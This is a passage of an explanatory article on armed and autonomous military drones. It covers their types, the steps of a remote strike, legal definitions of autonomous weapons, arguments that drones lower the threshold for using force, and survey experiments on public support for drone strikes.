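# Remotely Piloted and Autonomous Drones in War: The Case For and Against Expanding Them

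## What are armed drones, and which of them choose their own targets?

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a weapon or is itself the weapon. A person steers most of them through a camera, from a shelter a few kilometres away or from another continent. A smaller number have software that lets them pick out a target and attack it with no further human command. Public argument often treats these as the same, even though the worry about machines choosing whom to kill applies only to drones with targeting software, while nearly every armed drone raises the worry about pilots who face no danger.

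The United States carried out the first armed drone strikes with the Predator, a slow propeller aircraft built for surveillance and later fitted with anti-tank missiles. It struck in Afghanistan in October 2001 and in Yemen in November 2002. Such attacks were rare enough then to make headlines, but they became routine for a growing number of states and armed groups, according to Krähenmann and Dvaladze's *Humanitarian Concerns raised by the Use of Armed Drones*. Holland Michel's *Unarmed and Dangerous* (2020) reported that researchers could still confirm armed drones in only 12 of the 95 countries with active military drone fleets, though that count excluded small drones that destroy themselves on impact. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both sides began building these small, expendable drones by the million. The United States now plans an Autonomous Warfare Command,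 which would be the twelfth top-level headquarters running its military operations, according to Peniston's *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (2026).

Expansion is under way, and judging what more of these weapons would change requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If a drone makes a strike that a jet would have made anyway (substitution), the pilot is safer and the number of strikes stays the same. If the strike would not have happened without the drone, the drone has increased the use of force. The effects also depend on what a government buys. It might buy fifty long-endurance aircraft, a hundred thousand cheap quadcopters, or a software update that lets existing drones find their own targets, and evidence about one may be of little use in judging the others.

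### Three classes of drone

The figures below are rough, especially the prices, which depend on what the buyer counts. A large aircraft needs ground stations, satellite links and a big staff, and the airframe price doesn't include them.

| Class and example | Range | Price of one | Payload | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large remotely piloted aircraft (American MQ-9 Reaper) | About 1,850 km, with a day or so in the air | About $30 million | About 1,700 kg of sensors, bombs and missiles | Fighter aircraft and surface-to-air missiles |
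| One-way attack drone (Iranian Shahed-136) | 1,000 to 2,000 km | Tens of thousands of dollars | A warhead of about 50 kg | Guns, missiles, interceptor drones, jamming of satellite navigation |
| First-person-view drone | Usually 5 to 20 km | Several hundred dollars | One to three kilograms of explosive | Jamming, bad weather, nets, small arms |

The Reaper's great advantage is that it can watch one place for most of a day, attack, and fly home to be used again. But it is slow and easy to see on radar. Because it carries no crew, commanders can send it where they would hesitate to send a pilot, though Holland Michel notes that there is little sense in sending a drone that the enemy will probably shoot down before it can do its job. It also carries less powerful weapons than a large crewed aircraft. The heaviest bomb on any American drone in 2020 weighed 500 pounds, while the largest laser-guided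 bomb that crewed aircraft dropped weighed 5,000 pounds.

A one-way attack drone like the Shahed resembles a cheap, slow cruise missile. Someone enters the target's coordinates before launch, and no one controls the basic version after that. It suits fixed targets such as power stations and depots. Defenders can shoot it down fairly easily, so attackers send many at once.

First-person-view drones also often crash into their targets, but a person steers them there through the camera. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that acts as guardian of the law of war, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* on drones that people with no flight training can fly them. Many have low-resolution analogue cameras, and the ICRC warns that the poor picture makes it hard for the operator to tell a lawful target from an unlawful one, or to judge whether civilians are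 close by. A Reaper crew has a far better view of the ground. Advocates use the word "precision" for both weapons, but the two differ so much that the claim needs checking each time.

### A remote strike, step by step

An American strike with a Reaper involves people in at least three places. The pilot sits in a ground station, often in Nevada, beside a sensor operator who works the camera and the laser. A separate crew at an airfield nearer the target handles take-off and landing, because the satellite link adds a delay of a second or more. Intelligence analysts at another base watch the same video and tell the crew what they see. The commander who can approve an attack is usually in an operations centre in the region, with a lawyer available. If friendly troops are nearby, a controller with them or in the operations centre directs the aircraft.

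Most of the work is surveillance. Drones may take turns following one man for days or weeks with daytime and infrared cameras, while analysts map his routine, note whom he meets and try to work out whether he is a fighter. Most flights end without an attack. According to Holland Michel's figures, American Predators and Reapers released fewer than four weapons per hundred missions before 2014 and about 17 per hundred from 2014 to 2016. British Reapers made 398 strikes in 2,423 missions over Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018, while crewed British jets struck on 43 per cent of their missions.

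Long surveillance can mislead drone crews about who they are watching, though identification is the step where it ought to help most. In September 2016 American Reapers circled a base in Syria for two days. Their crews took the men there for Islamic State fighters, and fighter jets then bombed the base and killed more than 60 Syrian soldiers. The video clearly showed where the men were and what they were doing, but not whose side they were on. Holland Michel concludes that a highly praised source of intelligence can give even a careful unit false confidence.

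Before authorising a strike, the commander has to be satisfied about the target's identification, the rules of engagement in force and the likely harm to civilians. The decision usually goes higher up the chain of command when the expected harm is greater. At the front in Ukraine, a first-person-view drone team may complete this process in a couple of minutes with just a pilot in goggles, an assistant, and an officer in a bunker watching another drone's video feed.

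The pilot fires the missile, which follows a laser spot that the sensor operator holds on the target. At long range, the flight can last half a minute. If a child walks into view, the operator can sometimes divert the missile by moving the spot onto empty ground.

A drone can contribute to a strike without firing a weapon. Drone crews often mark a target with a laser for a crewed aircraft to hit, a practice called buddy lasing. Holland Michel cites a US Air Force tally of more than 1,660 such cases between January 2010 and February 2017. Cheap unarmed drones also spot targets for artillery. In August 2014, one appeared over a Ukrainian convoy shortly before shellfire destroyed more than 200 vehicles. Counts of "drone strikes" leave out these attacks, so they understate how much drones contribute to killing and can understate their role in attacks on wrongly identified targets.

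The last step is damage assessment. The aircraft stays overhead and films, and analysts judge from the video whether the target is dead and who else was hit. From several thousand metres, a camera can show bodies in a road quite well, but not those under a collapsed roof. In many places where these strikes happen, nobody from the attacking side checks the site in person.

### From autopilot to choosing a target

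In every step so far, a person chose the target. Software can take over some of the work without changing that, and the first task it took over was flying. A remotely piloted aircraft may stabilise itself, follow waypoints and keep its camera on a moving truck. *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, a US military research institute, still counts it as a remote system because the operator makes the decisions. A basic Shahed flies for hours with nobody at the controls, but a person picked the coordinates it flies to.

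Terminal guidance is mainly a response to jamming. A small drone tends to lose its radio link in the last few hundred metres, where the enemy's jammers are closest and the ground blocks the signal. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, the software tracks its image, and the drone carries on if the link drops. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a one-way attack drone that can circle before it dives). Early versions could pursue a selected target after losing their connection, though operators mostly flew them by hand until the final dive.

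Some drones use software to select their targets. A person launches the weapon into an area, and it attacks whatever its sensors match to a stored description. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a human activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The weapon responds to information from its surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, which it compares with a generalised "target profile". The definition excludes autonomous navigation, locking on to a target that a person defined beforehand, and software that only suggests targets to a human.

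In practice, the two differ in what the user knows at launch. With terminal guidance, the user knows that the weapon will hit a particular truck or nothing, barring an error. With an autonomous weapon, the user knows only that it may hit something resembling a truck, somewhere in the area, before it runs out of fuel.

Autonomous weapons do not require artificial intelligence. The ICRC's definition includes landmines, which explode when someone steps on them, and the automatic guns that ships use against incoming missiles. Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches for radar emissions and dives on the source, has arguably met the American definition since the early 1990s. Software can now recognise a wider range of targets. In February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator. According to the ICRC, though, militaries still mostly use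 autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and supervised by a person who can intervene.

The American definition, in Pentagon Directive 3000.09, sounds almost identical: a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The difference lies in the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category, which covers weapons that engage only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A group might be a particular formation of enemy tanks. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, the directive does not make clear whether an operator has still selected the targets. On the ICRC's wording the answer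 is probably no, since the software would be matching tanks to a profile.

Other governments define autonomous weapons differently. In 2011 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction". *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, takes this to imply something near general artificial intelligence. A state with such a definition could support a ban on autonomous weapons without giving up anything it owned or planned to build. Governments also differ on how much human involvement to require. The United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgement", while France holds that a human must stay in the decision-making loop, according to Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026). The American directive prohibits no type of weapon and only sets out which ones need an extra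 round of review, as Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains, though it is widely misread as a ban. In mid-2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

Government experts have converged somewhat on how to describe autonomous weapons. In July 2026, those meeting under the CCW, the UN convention through which states discuss limits on particular weapons, produced a draft report with a shared description. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls that description workable and urges states not to weaken it. In November, the states agreed to more talks but did not firmly commit to rules, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

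Even under a better definition, the same drone could count as autonomous or not depending on its settings. The Altius, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself and could plausibly complete an attack alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that in practice an operator makes the final decision. The manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2 also says that a human carries out the strike. After a UN report on the drone's use in Libya, however, some analysts concluded that it had attacked with no operator connected, which the manufacturer disputes. Nobody can tell whether a drone was used autonomously by examining its wreckage or seeing it in a parade.

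### Two bodies of law

Two separate sets of rules apply to a drone strike, and a strike can satisfy one while breaking the other. The law on resorting to force (*jus ad bellum*) governs whether a state may use force on another state's territory. The UN Charter allows this in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and a state may also act with the consent of the other state's government. The law on conduct in war, or international humanitarian law, governs how the fighting is done and binds both sides, whoever started the war. Attackers must aim only at fighters and military objectives (distinction), must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain (proportionality), and must take feasible steps to avoid civilian harm (precautions).

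Heyns, Akande and colleagues argue in *The International Law Framework Regulating the Use of Armed Drones* that each strike must comply with every body of law that applies, including human rights law. If a state kills an enemy commander on an empty road in a country that posed no threat and never consented to the strike, the way it carried out the attack may be lawful, but its decision to use force there may still be illegal. A state acting in lawful self-defence can also commit a crime with a single missile.

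Neither set of rules singles out drones. The ICRC treats them like weapons launched from crewed aircraft: no treaty specifically bans them, and operators' distance from the battlefield does not reduce their duties. It considers the existing rules binding on autonomous weapons but incomplete, and wants new ones.

The hardest legal disputes about targeted killing are over whether an armed conflict exists. In armed conflict, a state may attack an enemy fighter without first trying to arrest him. Outside armed conflict, as the ICRC explained in *The use of armed drones must comply with laws* (2013), national law and human rights law apply instead, with the standards of policing, which allow killing only as a last resort. The same strike can therefore be an ordinary act of war or an unlawful killing, and the ICRC and some states have disagreed about which situations count as armed conflict.

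## Why might removing the pilot make leaders readier to use force?

The law limits when leaders can use force, but they also hold back because pilots and soldiers may die and voters may blame the government that sent them. In its 2011 doctrine on uncrewed aircraft, in a passage reprinted in Peace News' *Arms and the man*, the British defence ministry counted the risk to a country's own forces among the things that limit aggressive policy. It warned that removing some of war's horror might "make war more likely". It also held that saving aircrew is "in itself morally justified", which critics of drones usually accept. In Cato Unbound's *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (2012), David Cortright said he did not object to keeping soldiers safe, but feared that drones would weaken moral and political constraints on starting to use force.

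The argument is that with no crew aboard, the attacking side expects fewer casualties, so fewer people at home oppose the attack. Leaders then risk less political damage and approve more strikes. Drone Wars UK, a British campaign group, argues that the prospect of television footage of families waiting for coffins has restrained politicians, and that without it they may choose a quick strike over slow diplomacy.

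Each step in this argument depends on an assumption that can fail. Removing the pilot reduces casualties only if a crew would have been in real danger. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, point out that an enemy could shoot down every American drone without killing anyone, which isn't true of any crewed fleet. But a crewed jet flying high over a country with weak air defences is also fairly safe.

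Fewer casualties reduce opposition to a war only if people opposed it because of casualties. Walsh and Schulzke report that American support for the wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan fell as military deaths rose, but they also cite research in which Americans tolerated the risk of casualties when important interests were at stake. Their own survey experiments found effects they call "nuanced".

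Opposition at home matters most to a leader who faces voters. A dictator may care less, and so may a president whose strikes are secret. Even for these leaders, a pilot is a liability because the enemy can capture one. When the Soviet Union captured Gary Powers in 1960, the American government had to admit to its U-2 spy flights.

Removing the pilot leads to more strikes only if leaders had wanted some strikes and rejected them because they might lose a pilot. If they held back because they didn't know where the targets were, removing the pilot would not by itself lead to more strikes.

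### A decision rule and an example

The chain fits into a simple rule. A leader uses force when:

expected benefit > expected military cost + expected financial cost + expected political cost

"Expected" means weighted by probability, so a 5 per cent chance of losing a crew counts 5 per cent as much as certainly losing one.

In this invented example, points measure only how much a leader cares about each thing. The leader is considering an attack on an armed group's camp abroad. Success would be worth 50 points and has a 60 per cent chance, so the expected benefit is 30. An attack by crewed aircraft has a 5 per cent chance of losing a crew. The leader counts that as a loss of 200 points in military terms and 300 in political terms, so the expected losses are 10 and 15. The leader also counts the fuel and bombs used as a loss of 6 points and foreign protests as a loss of 8.

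| | Crewed aircraft | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | 30 | 30 |
| Military cost of losing a crew | 10 | 0 |
| Financial cost | 6 | 6 |
| Political cost at home of losing a crew | 15 | 0 |
| Political cost abroad | 8 | 8 |
| Balance | −9 | +16 |
| Decision | Rejected | Approved |

The camp is no more dangerous than before, but the leader now attacks it, and would do the same with any target whose expected benefit is between 14 and 39 points. The leader would have sent pilots on an attack worth 50 points, so the drone only replaces them there, and the leader still wouldn't launch an attack worth 10.

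Drones are less likely to change a leader's decision about a high-stakes war. Suppose a neighbour invades, holding the country is worth 1,000 points, and the losses from fighting, mostly deaths among ground troops, come to 600. If drones save the same 25 points in aircrew, the balance rises from +400 to +425, and the leader fights either way. For a large war of choice worth 500 points, the balance rises from −100 to −75, and the leader stays out either way. The argument therefore applies to small, optional uses of force, which usually means large remotely piloted aircraft striking abroad. It has little bearing on Ukraine's first-person-view drones, since Ukraine would have resisted the invasion without them.

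A task force of former American officials warned in the Stimson Center's *Recommendations and Report of the Task Force on US Drone Policy* (2014) that drones may encourage the United States to pursue targets that would not be worth the risk to aircrews or special forces. It concluded that drones had allowed the American campaign of targeted killing to be much larger, though it did not think they had caused it.

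In the preface to Acheson, Bolton and colleagues' *The Humanitarian Impact of Drones* (2017), Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, worries about a world in which people far from danger can press a button to remove someone they see as a threat, and so have less reason to look for other solutions. The effect is hard to see in any single strike, and Heyns finds it hard to name a difference in principle between one missile from an F-16 and the same missile from a drone.

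### Is it really about casualties?

The example puts most of the saving in the two rows for a lost crew. Di Nucci, in *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War*, accepts that drones may make force easier but doubts that avoiding crew losses is the reason. He cites a May 2013 speech in which President Obama defended drone strikes and warned that other kinds of operation could make Americans look like an occupying army and set off an international crisis. In the example, that concern belongs under political cost abroad. Di Nucci adds that drone operations are harder for journalists to report on and go through different procedures. The Stimson Center's task force likewise noted that drones are relatively invisible, which lets host governments deny having agreed to the strikes.

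One speech is weak evidence, and Di Nucci concedes that a president's public reasons may not be the real ones. But why leaders might strike more often matters for policy. If they do so because nobody notices, a duty to publish each strike would restore some restraint. Publication would do much less if they do so because no pilot can die, and a long-range missile would then be as tempting as a drone.

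Di Nucci also suggests that enemies who cannot reach a state's soldiers may attack its civilians instead, so the state could find it easier to go to war and yet lose more of its own people. He offers no evidence that this has happened. But voters might not connect a bombing at home with a strike abroad, and then the leader would not lose support over it.

Lower expected losses may also lead to tougher demands instead of more strikes. Walsh and Schulzke explain this with the idea of a bargaining range, the set of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. In another invented case, two sides dispute something worth 100 points. The attacker has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and each side would lose 20 points by fighting. The attacker therefore expects 40 points from war (60 minus 20) and will accept any deal worth more. The defender expects 20 (40 minus 20) and will concede up to 80. If drones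 cut the attacker's losses to 5, the attacker wants at least 55. The bargaining range shrinks from 40 points to 25, but a deal is still possible, and a weaker state might give up more to get one. If a government refuses to negotiate with an armed group, there is no deal to adjust, so lower losses are more likely to lead to strikes.

### Moral hazard

The decision rule includes only what the leader cares about, so harm to foreigners enters it only if someone makes the leader face consequences for it. John Kaag and Sarah Kreps base their case on this point in *The Moral Hazard of Drones*, a 2012 essay in The Stone, the *New York Times*'s philosophy forum. Moral hazard is an idea from insurance, in which a driver whose insurer pays for all damage may take less care. In their view, drones put governments in that driver's position. They open with Plato's story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a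 ring that makes him invisible and turns to crime once nobody can catch him. They argue that being able to kill particular people without losing troops does not mean that a state should do so.

Suppose that the attack on the camp would also do 40 points of harm to nearby villagers, but the leader notices only the 8 points of foreign protest. If the villagers count in full, the downsides of the drone strike total 46 points and the benefits 30, so it should not happen, yet to the leader it looks like a gain of 16. Before drones, the danger to the pilots would have stopped the attack, but only by luck. That danger has nothing to do with how many people live near the camp, and it would also have stopped an attack that harmed no villagers. The cost argument alone gives a reason to expect more strikes, and moral hazard gives a reason to expect that some of those additional strikes will do more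 harm than good.

Kenneth Anderson, an American law professor, thinks the objection is confused. In *Efficiency in Bello and Ad Bellum*, Anderson (2012) argues that if drones do reduce civilian deaths, critics seem to be complaining that war has become too humane. He replies that "easier" does not mean "too easy", and that the critics borrow from economics a notion of maximum overall welfare that has little application to war. He is right that more strikes are not necessarily too many, but critics don't need a theory of the ideal number. They only need to show that the people who decide on strikes leave some of the harm out of account, as the leader does in the example.

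Kaag and Kreps also fear carelessness in choosing whom to kill. In a passage in Foreign Policy In Focus' *As Drones Grown More Precise Their Targets Become Increasingly Vague*, they contrast the accuracy of the weapons with the vagueness of terms such as "enemy combatant" and "contingent threat". Accuracy is no help if the definition of a legitimate target is loose. The political philosopher Michael Walzer (2016) argues in *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare* that the moral rules for targeted killing are the same for every weapon, but that low risk and limited political backlash tempt leaders to relax them. He thinks American presidents did so without public debate.

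The same temptation affects when a campaign ends, because leaders apply the rule again each time they consider stopping. Strikes do not settle the local conflicts that produce militants, as the Stimson Center's task force observed, so there is usually still some threat that gives leaders a reason to continue. A drone campaign also creates little of the public pressure to stop that can build when troops are dying.

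### More small wars, fewer large ones

The leader in the example could only attack the camp or leave it alone. Some leaders would also consider an invasion, and drones may make an invasion less likely. Brunstetter and Braun (2011) predict in *The Implications of Drones on the Just War Tradition* that large wars will come later or not at all, while small uses of force will become routine.

One argument rests on the principle of last resort, which in traditional just war thinking requires a state to try the reasonable alternatives before going to war. A drone strike lets a leader deal with a threat using far less force than an invasion, so it can delay the point at which an invasion is the only option left. But leaders may regard the strike itself as short of war and therefore not subject to last resort. They may then kill suspects without first trying to arrest them or keep watching them.

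Drones can change the decisions of two leaders considering the camp in opposite ways. The first expects invading the area to score +5 and an air strike with pilots to score −9, so without drones this leader invades. With drones, this leader chooses a drone strike instead, at +16. The second leader values the strikes the same way but puts an invasion at −50, so this leader does nothing without drones and attacks with them. Drones therefore prevent a war in the first case and cause an attack in the second. Which effect is larger overall depends on how many leaders are in each position and how much worse an invasion is than a strike.

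An invasion can kill far more people than a drone campaign. Brunstetter and Braun compare an estimate that drones killed at most 2,283 people in Pakistan between 2004 and 2011 with some 34,500 civilian deaths in Iraq in 2006 alone. That comparison favours drones only if the United States would otherwise have fought a large war in Pakistan, and the Stimson Center's task force thought that without drones the United States would have made far fewer strikes.

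Brunstetter and Braun qualify their prediction in two ways. First, drones can replace a large war only while the country where they strike tolerates them. If Pakistan had withdrawn its tacit consent, it could have treated the next strike as an act of war. Second, they describe a "drone myth", the belief that advanced drones make success more likely and reduce harm. Leaders who believe it overestimate the chance of success and underestimate the harm, so they may approve strikes that fail even by their own standards.

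### Would a lower threshold help to stop atrocities?

Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu accept that drones lower the threshold for using force but argue that this could be good, because governments that fear casualties stay out of wars they ought to join. Their main example is Rwanda in 1994, where the Clinton administration did not intervene against the genocide. According to Di Nucci, they also think that fear of losses made the 1999 intervention in Kosovo less effective. The philosopher Daniel Statman likewise expects safer soldiers to make states more willing to intervene, according to Ethik und Militär (2014), a journal of military ethics.

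The decision rule partly supports this. Stopping a massacre abroad usually brings the intervening state little direct benefit, so even a modest expected loss can be enough to decide against it. Removing casualties therefore matters most in these cases. Drone Wars UK's *Killing by Remote Control* (2013), a review of the book that contains the essay, dismisses the idea as "nonsense" but gives little argument against it.

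A better objection is that drones remove the danger to pilots, whereas governments were deterred by the danger to troops on the ground. Eggert notes in *Harming the Beneficiaries of Humanitarian Intervention* that the interventions in Bosnia, Kosovo and Libya killed over a thousand civilians, while the intervening states suffered no casualties. If so, air campaigns against weak states were already nearly free of risk with pilots aboard. On the ground, by contrast, 18 American soldiers had died in Somalia the year before the Rwandan genocide. Men with machetes did much of the killing in Rwanda, in villages and at roadblocks. A drone could have attacked a militia or a radio mast, but it could not have guarded a church full of refugees.

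If pilots were already almost safe over weak states, removing them saves few lives there and cannot by itself explain many additional strikes. This also weakens the case against drones, because critics would have to rely more on drones' other advantages, such as deniability and the ability to watch a target for days.

Beauchamp and Savulescu refute the claim that a lower threshold for using force is always bad. But as Di Nucci points out, they do not show that it is good on balance, which would require the good interventions to outweigh all the other uses of force that drones make easier. Jeff McMahan adds in his *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control* that nobody can reserve drones for just causes, because they make aggression safer as well as rescue.

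### Does the argument prove too much?

Armies adopt new equipment because it reduces what they lose by fighting. In *Drones, counterfactuals, and equilibria*, a draft from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Ord (2014) applies this reasoning to medicine. Ambulances and blood transfusions also reduce those losses by saving soldiers' lives, so they presumably make war more frequent. Ord sees no reason why medicine that saves a thousand lives should encourage war less than drones that save as many. Conscription, by contrast, should make wars rarer because it puts voters' and politicians' children at risk.

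Ord thinks the argument is sound and that it also casts some doubt on battlefield medicine. Some defenders of drones instead treat the comparison with medicine as a refutation, reasoning that since nobody wants to ban field hospitals, something must be wrong with the argument. The comparison does show that drones aren't unique in making war easier for leaders to choose, but a harm that drones share with ambulances is still a harm. Ord also passes over a difference between the two. An ambulance treats people after they have been in danger, whereas a drone lets the attacker strike without putting any of its own people in danger, so it can remove almost all of the political risk.

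Ord's more useful criticism is that critics don't work out whether more wars, with fewer deaths in each, would mean more or fewer deaths overall. That depends on what economists call elasticity, here the percentage change in the number of wars divided by the percentage change in a country's own losses per war. In an invented case, a country fights ten wars, each of which kills 100 of its own people and 500 on the other side. Drones halve its losses per war, and it fights 15 wars instead of ten (an elasticity of one, the top of the range that Ord considers typical). Its own deaths fall from 1,000 to 750. Deaths on the other side rise from 5,000 to 7,500 if each war remains as deadly for them, and drones would have to make each war at least a third less deadly for them to prevent any rise. The country with the drones benefits and its opponents are harmed, which is the moral hazard argument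 again. Ord gives no estimate of the real elasticity and asks economists to find one.

He also insists on comparing equilibria, meaning the situations after everyone has adjusted. Suppose that the armed group in the first example buys one-way attack drones and can now hit the leader's own cities. This adds 20 points to the leader's expected losses from striking the camp, bringing them to 34 against a benefit of 30, so the leader drops the strike again. Restraint is nearly back to its old level, though both sides are now better armed. Ord suspects that earlier methods of bombarding cities increased the overall losses from war once every side had them, and Walsh and Schulzke note that nuclear weapons may have prevented wars for a similar reason. Ord concludes that drones may make force easier to use only temporarily, which somewhat weakens the objection without refuting it.

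A temporary advantage can still last a long time. From 2002, the United States mostly used its armed drones against militants who could neither shoot them down nor easily hit back in other ways. By 2018, when Walsh and Schulzke published their book, it had made hundreds of such strikes.

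## What do surveys, experiments and statistics show about readiness to use force?

Nobody knows how many strikes the United States would have made without drones, so the hundreds it made with them do not by themselves show that drones made it readier to use force. Researchers have therefore tested the steps of the argument separately, mostly with survey experiments. They randomly assign each participant to read one version of a story about a planned attack. If the versions differ only in whether the attack uses drones or paratroopers, a difference in support for the attack comes from either that choice or chance.

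### Expected casualties and public support

Walsh and Schulzke tested whether Americans expect drones to save soldiers' lives and whether that makes them more willing to attack. Participants read a scenario in which al Qaeda had set up bases in Yemen and was planning attacks on American targets. Some read that drones would strike the bases without putting American personnel at risk. Others read that the attack would use paratroopers, or crewed aircraft that the militants probably could not shoot down. The experiment included 1,000 adults recruited by the polling company YouGov to represent the American population, and 1,202 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks.

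People who read about paratroopers expected more American casualties and supported the attack somewhat less. In the representative sample, their odds of choosing the most favourable answer were 28 per cent lower than those of people who read about drones. But many people in every group wanted the attack to go ahead, and neither sample showed a statistically significant difference between crewed aircraft and drones.

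The drone story had told its readers that no Americans would be at risk, so they naturally expected few casualties. Another of Walsh and Schulzke's experiments avoided this problem by not mentioning American casualties until the questions at the end. In that experiment, 1,000 people each compared five pairs of attacks, described only by a few features such as the weapon, the purpose, the chance of success and the likely harm to civilians. Respondents afterwards rated crewed air strikes as much riskier for Americans than drone strikes, but they had been almost as willing to choose a crewed strike as a drone strike. So people expect drones to protect American personnel, as the argument assumes, but taking the pilot out of the aircraft barely changed their support. They cared more about keeping soldiers off the ground, which crewed aircraft do equally well.

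Even the gap in public support between using drones and using ground troops was modest. It was about as large as the gap between attacking to stop terrorism and attacking to protect oil shipments, and smaller than the effect of a high risk to civilians. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that choosing drones over troops could tip the balance only where opinion is closely divided. More than 70 per cent of Americans supported the 2003 invasion of Iraq, even though it involved ground troops.

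Members of the public also showed little sign of believing the "drone myth" that Brunstetter and Braun described. They gave much the same estimates of the chance of success and of civilian deaths whether they had read about drones, jets or paratroopers. The experiments did not include presidents or generals, who may still believe the myth.

### Twelve versions of one attack

The purpose of an attack mattered more than the weapon. Walsh and Schulzke wrote twelve stories, all set in Yemen, that combined the three means of attack with four purposes, and gave each story to about 300 people. The table, calculated from their regression results, compares the odds of a more favourable answer with the odds among people who read about drones. Halving odds of 2 to 1, for example, lowers support from 67 to 50 per cent.

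| Purpose of the attack | Ground troops instead of drones | Crewed aircraft instead of drones |
|---|---|---|
| Killing al Qaeda leaders who plan to attack the United States | 37% lower | 21% lower, which may be chance |
| Stopping atrocities by Yemen's army | 50% lower | No difference |
| Destroying missiles that threaten oil tankers | 54% lower | 43% lower |
| Protecting a friendly government from rebels | 54% lower | 27% lower |

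Replacing drones with ground troops cut support by 15 to 20 percentage points for most of these purposes, and by about half as much for counterterrorism. Fighting al Qaeda was so popular that sending ground troops against it drew more support than sending drones for any other purpose. Depending on the purpose, roughly 20 to 40 per cent of respondents opposed the attack even when drones would carry it out.

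The public supports force more when it involves drones rather than ground troops, for every purpose tested. Compared with crewed aircraft, drones have a clear advantage in public support only in the tanker and rebel scenarios. For the American campaigns against militants, the comparison with aircraft is often more realistic, because a president without drones could have sent jets.

It is not clear why drones' advantage over jets should depend on the purpose. Walsh and Schulzke suggest that people accept some danger to aircrews to stop terrorism or genocide. But respondents thought counterterrorism was by far the most important of the four purposes, and humanitarian intervention was unpopular whatever the weapon, so importance alone cannot explain the pattern. Each story had a few hundred respondents, so some of the pattern may be due to chance.

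The humanitarian result counts somewhat against Beauchamp and Savulescu's hope that drones will make it easier to stop massacres. Drones won much more support than ground troops, but no more than jets. Support was low even for a drone mission, which suggests that fear of casualties is not the only thing that keeps states out of such wars.

### A failed replication

McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, argue that earlier experiments may have overstated even the gap in support between using drones and sending ground troops, because leaders choose weapons to suit the conflict. Someone who reads that paratroopers are going in may picture a longer and bloodier war, and object to that more than to the danger the paratroopers face. The experiment would then compare reactions to two different wars, though the researchers meant to change only the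 weapon.

McDonald and Walsh designed a study to address this problem and found that support did not differ between people who read about drone strikes and people who read about ground troops. FORRT, a project that tracks replications, lists the study as a failed replication of Walsh and Schulzke's result. James Igoe Walsh worked on both studies, so hostility to the original finding is unlikely to explain the failure.

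Some of the earlier evidence still holds despite this failure. In the experiment with paired attacks, respondents knew the purpose, the chance of success and the likely harm to civilians, and still preferred drones to ground troops. But they did not know how long the operation would last or how many soldiers it would need, and may have guessed both. The claim that fewer expected casualties mean less opposition at home therefore has only weak support, at least when the enemy cannot threaten aircraft.

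### When the pilot would be in real danger

Results differ when the pilot might well be shot down. In 2016 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asked people to imagine that their country or a close ally was in a territorial dispute. The military proposed sending aircraft into the disputed area, where they would have a 50 per cent chance of being shot down. Half the respondents read about drones and half about crewed aircraft. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, by Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald (2017), compares the answers of 259 Americans, 263 Indians and 656 people with an interest in the subject, whom it calls experts. Nearly half of the experts had served in the armed forces, and a similar share had worked with drones.

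All three groups were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft, though the size of the gap is uncertain. Almost 52 per cent of the Americans approved of sending drones, and approval for crewed aircraft was 10 per cent lower, according to the published text. Only about 130 people read each version, so a ten-point gap could easily be chance. Yet Horowitz and colleagues describe the difference as statistically significant and the largest among the three groups, so the true gap was probably wider. A press summary, AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*, gives almost 70 per cent for drones and 38 for crewed aircraft but doesn't specify the group.

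Among the Americans, 72 per cent would approve of shooting down a foreign drone over the disputed territory, compared with 45 per cent for a crewed aircraft. They were also much less willing to retaliate for the loss of a US drone than for a crewed US aircraft. A state that sends drones more freely may therefore also lose them more often to hostile fire.

Together with Walsh and Schulzke's experiments, the survey suggests that removing the pilot matters when the pilot would otherwise be in danger. But the studies also involved different actions, and sending an aircraft into disputed airspace is a smaller step than bombing someone.

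Walsh and Schulzke point out that drones should help most with public opinion against an enemy that can shoot down aircraft, but commanders have least use for a slow drone against such an enemy. Their point concerns large remotely piloted aircraft, and the problem is smaller for cheap one-way attack drones.

### Do drones make voters careless?

Kaag and Kreps's moral hazard argument concerns a different kind of readiness, the willingness to attack when there is a better option. Walsh and Schulzke tested this with a story about American forces who were about to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge from militants. More than 1,100 people each read one of six versions, which varied whether the attack used drones, jets or ground troops, and whether the defence secretary called the decision easy, because the alternatives were unlikely to work, or difficult, because they were likely to work.

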